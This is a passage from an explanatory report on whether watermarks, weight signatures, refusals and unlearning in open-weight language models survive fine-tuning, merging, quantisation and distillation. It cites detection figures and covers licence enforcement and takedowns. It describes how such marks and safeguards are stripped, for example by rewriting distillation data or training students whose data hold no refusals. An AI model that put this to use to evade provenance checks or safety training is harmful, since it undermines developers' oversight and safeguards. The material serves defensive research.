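| 1,500 steps of mathematics training | 8% | 17% |

Compression barely weakens the watermark, but merging and fine-tuning remove most of it from single passages. Exactly how long it lasts differs between studies. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, Xue and colleagues detected the ordinary green-list watermark in 23% of passages after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics. Gloaguen and colleagues had earlier detected it in 55% after 2,500 steps, using an older Llama model.

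A watermark can also be detectable over many tokens even when the detector flags few single passages. If the detector catches 8% of passages at a 1% false-alarm rate, the average passage has a *z* of about 0.9, or a green share of roughly 28%. Over 10,000 tokens, that share would give a *z* of about 6.5, so a developer who can query an altered copy could still recognise it. A student trained on the altered copy's answers would have a weaker bias, perhaps one or two percentage points above chance, and the developer would need several times as many tokens to detect it.

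*WoE Wrote It?* reports that its watermark, which changes only three experts, fades more slowly on web text. Across eight mixture-of-experts models, the detector caught an average of 92.5% of 300-token texts. After 1,000 steps of further training, it caught 60.4% and 65.5% for the two models tested, compared with 17–19% for the ordinary green list and 37–39% for GaussMark. With the weights stored in four bits, it caught 89.5% and 86.4%. Rewriting the texts with another model lowered detection the most, to 34.9% and 57.0%. A distiller could rewrite training data in the same way.

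*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* describes a training method that helps watermarks survive merging. At each step, it mixes the current model with its unmarked original in random proportions and trains the mixture to write watermarked text. With one common merging algorithm, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. The paper also studies the common case of merging two models that descend from the same published model, so both started with the watermark. Fine-tuning on German or mathematics had lowered detection in that subject from about 98% to 15–25%. After two such descendants trained with the new method were merged, detection was higher than in either of them.

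Bakshi and colleagues put the watermark in the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. Their altered layer chooses one of a limited number of green lists based on the meaning of the text so far. After instruction training, the detector caught 70% of the model's answers to instructions, compared with 9% for the ordinary green list. Limiting the number of lists might also help the watermark survive distillation, since a student would see each list many times, but this is a guess.

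OpenMark, the output-layer mark and the merge-resistant mark were tested on altered copies of the marked model. Of the newer methods in this comparison, only *WoE Wrote It?* tests a new student trained on the marked model's answers, and its teacher was unaltered. The full sequence in the invented case, where the teacher is retrained and then used to train a new student, seems to be untested for chatbots.

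### What happens to the safeguards

Refusals have the same weakness as secret questions, because everyday prompts don't trigger them and a student can copy them only if its training data contain some. Making the published model resist tampering doesn't change this, since the distiller never has to alter it and the student has separate weights that nobody has trained to refuse.

This fits Gu and colleagues' result for Alpaca, which barely learned to refuse from a safety-trained teacher after they removed refusals from the training data. Alpaca's rate of harmful answers still fell by nine percentage points on 200 questions, about twice the standard error. The teacher may have made it slightly more cautious, or the difference may be chance. If the data had contained refusals, Alpaca would presumably have learned to refuse similar requests, but this experiment didn't test that.

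Another kind of safeguard is to leave the teacher without certain abilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models whose training they fully controlled. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the ability to remove. A second model of the same design was trained only on the English. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities, one starting as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

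Both students imitated the English-only model almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained them on Korean for up to 500 steps, the student that began as a bilingual copy quickly recovered the language. The student that began from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. The result was the same when the goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

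The bilingual copy still had its Korean in the weights, although its outputs no longer showed it. A new student learns only from those outputs, so it doesn't acquire the hidden Korean, for much the same reason that it doesn't acquire a signature in the weights.

Developers usually don't have an English-only model to imitate, but they can apply "unlearning", which trains a finished model to stop showing an ability. On its own, unlearning is shallow, and a little further training brings the ability back. Lee and colleagues applied three unlearning methods, then distilled each resulting model into a new student with random weights. These students relearned the ability much more slowly, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

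Distillation can't improve on a teacher whose unlearning went badly. One unlearning method left the arithmetic teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, while another left it with 1.3% and 80%. The student distilled from the first teacher was also less resistant to relearning.

A full distillation from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version that damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. If $\theta$ stands for the unlearned weights and *N* for random noise, the damaged weights are

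$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

The unlearned model then serves as the teacher for its damaged copy. A larger α erases more of the hidden ability but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. On Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, it made knowledge about biological weapons and hacking harder to recover, but the model's score on the general MMLU exam fell by 4.88%. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too briefly, using data equal to 0.015% of the original training set.

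In the invented case, the published model lacked the omitted biology, so the student did not learn it from that model. If the student can answer questions on it, the knowledge most likely came from the model that the distiller started with. Lee and colleagues' students started from random weights, but most distillers start with a finished model that was trained on a large part of the web. Alpaca was already giving harmful answers before Gu and colleagues distilled anything into it.

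The published model may still have indirectly made the student more dangerous. Distillation can pass on general skill in reasoning or programming, which could make the student's existing knowledge more useful. Leaving biology out of the teacher's training doesn't prevent this.

The protection is also weaker for an ability that the developer only suppressed. If someone retrains a copy of the model until the ability returns, a student model can learn it from the copy's answers. If the published model never learned the ability, the distiller would have to get it from other data and would gain little from using the published model.

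### What the developer could do with a match

If the developer tests the new model's answers and finds the green-list watermark carried by the published weights, that would suggest the new model learned from the published model's text. If the new model's parameter file were also available and the signature matched, the new model would be an altered copy, which is a simpler claim than distillation.

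Either finding could support a complaint under the model's licence. Gloaguen and colleagues say fingerprints for open-weight models are mainly for enforcing licences, some of which forbid commercial use, but they add that no precedent settles whether such licences are enforceable. A claim over a student model is even harder, because the licence would have to cover models trained on the published model's answers, and whoever trained the student would have to be bound by it.

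The developer could also ask a website that hosts the student, or a company that sells access to it, to take it down. A host would want to see the evidence, which would raise the usual questions about false alarms, access to the key, and whether the student picked up the watermark innocently. Innocent exposure is especially common here because everyone who runs the published model produces watermarked text and may publish it.

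The newer detectors make it harder to state how strong the evidence is. Bakshi and colleagues' detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. The typical score for innocent text depends on who wrote it, so there is no universal p-value. The detector in *WoE Wrote It?* uses a threshold set from example texts. It flagged slightly more than the intended 1% of texts by students of unmarked teachers, and the researchers recommend adding texts by such students to the examples. Both methods also require the developer to keep the unmarked original weights secret, so they don't suit a developer that has already published them, and an independent examiner would need access to them.

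A match wouldn't reveal who trained the student. Everyone who downloads the published model gets the same file, so a message hidden in its watermark can't identify one recipient, whereas an API could give each customer a different message. The hosting site may have download records, but a popular model is downloaded a great many times. The company offering the student is easier to find, but it may have got the student from someone else.

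The developer also could not recall the published model or the student. A takedown removes one public copy of the student, but not the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who has the published model can train another student from it. The developer can still use the finding when deciding whether to publish the weights of its next model and which abilities to leave out of it.
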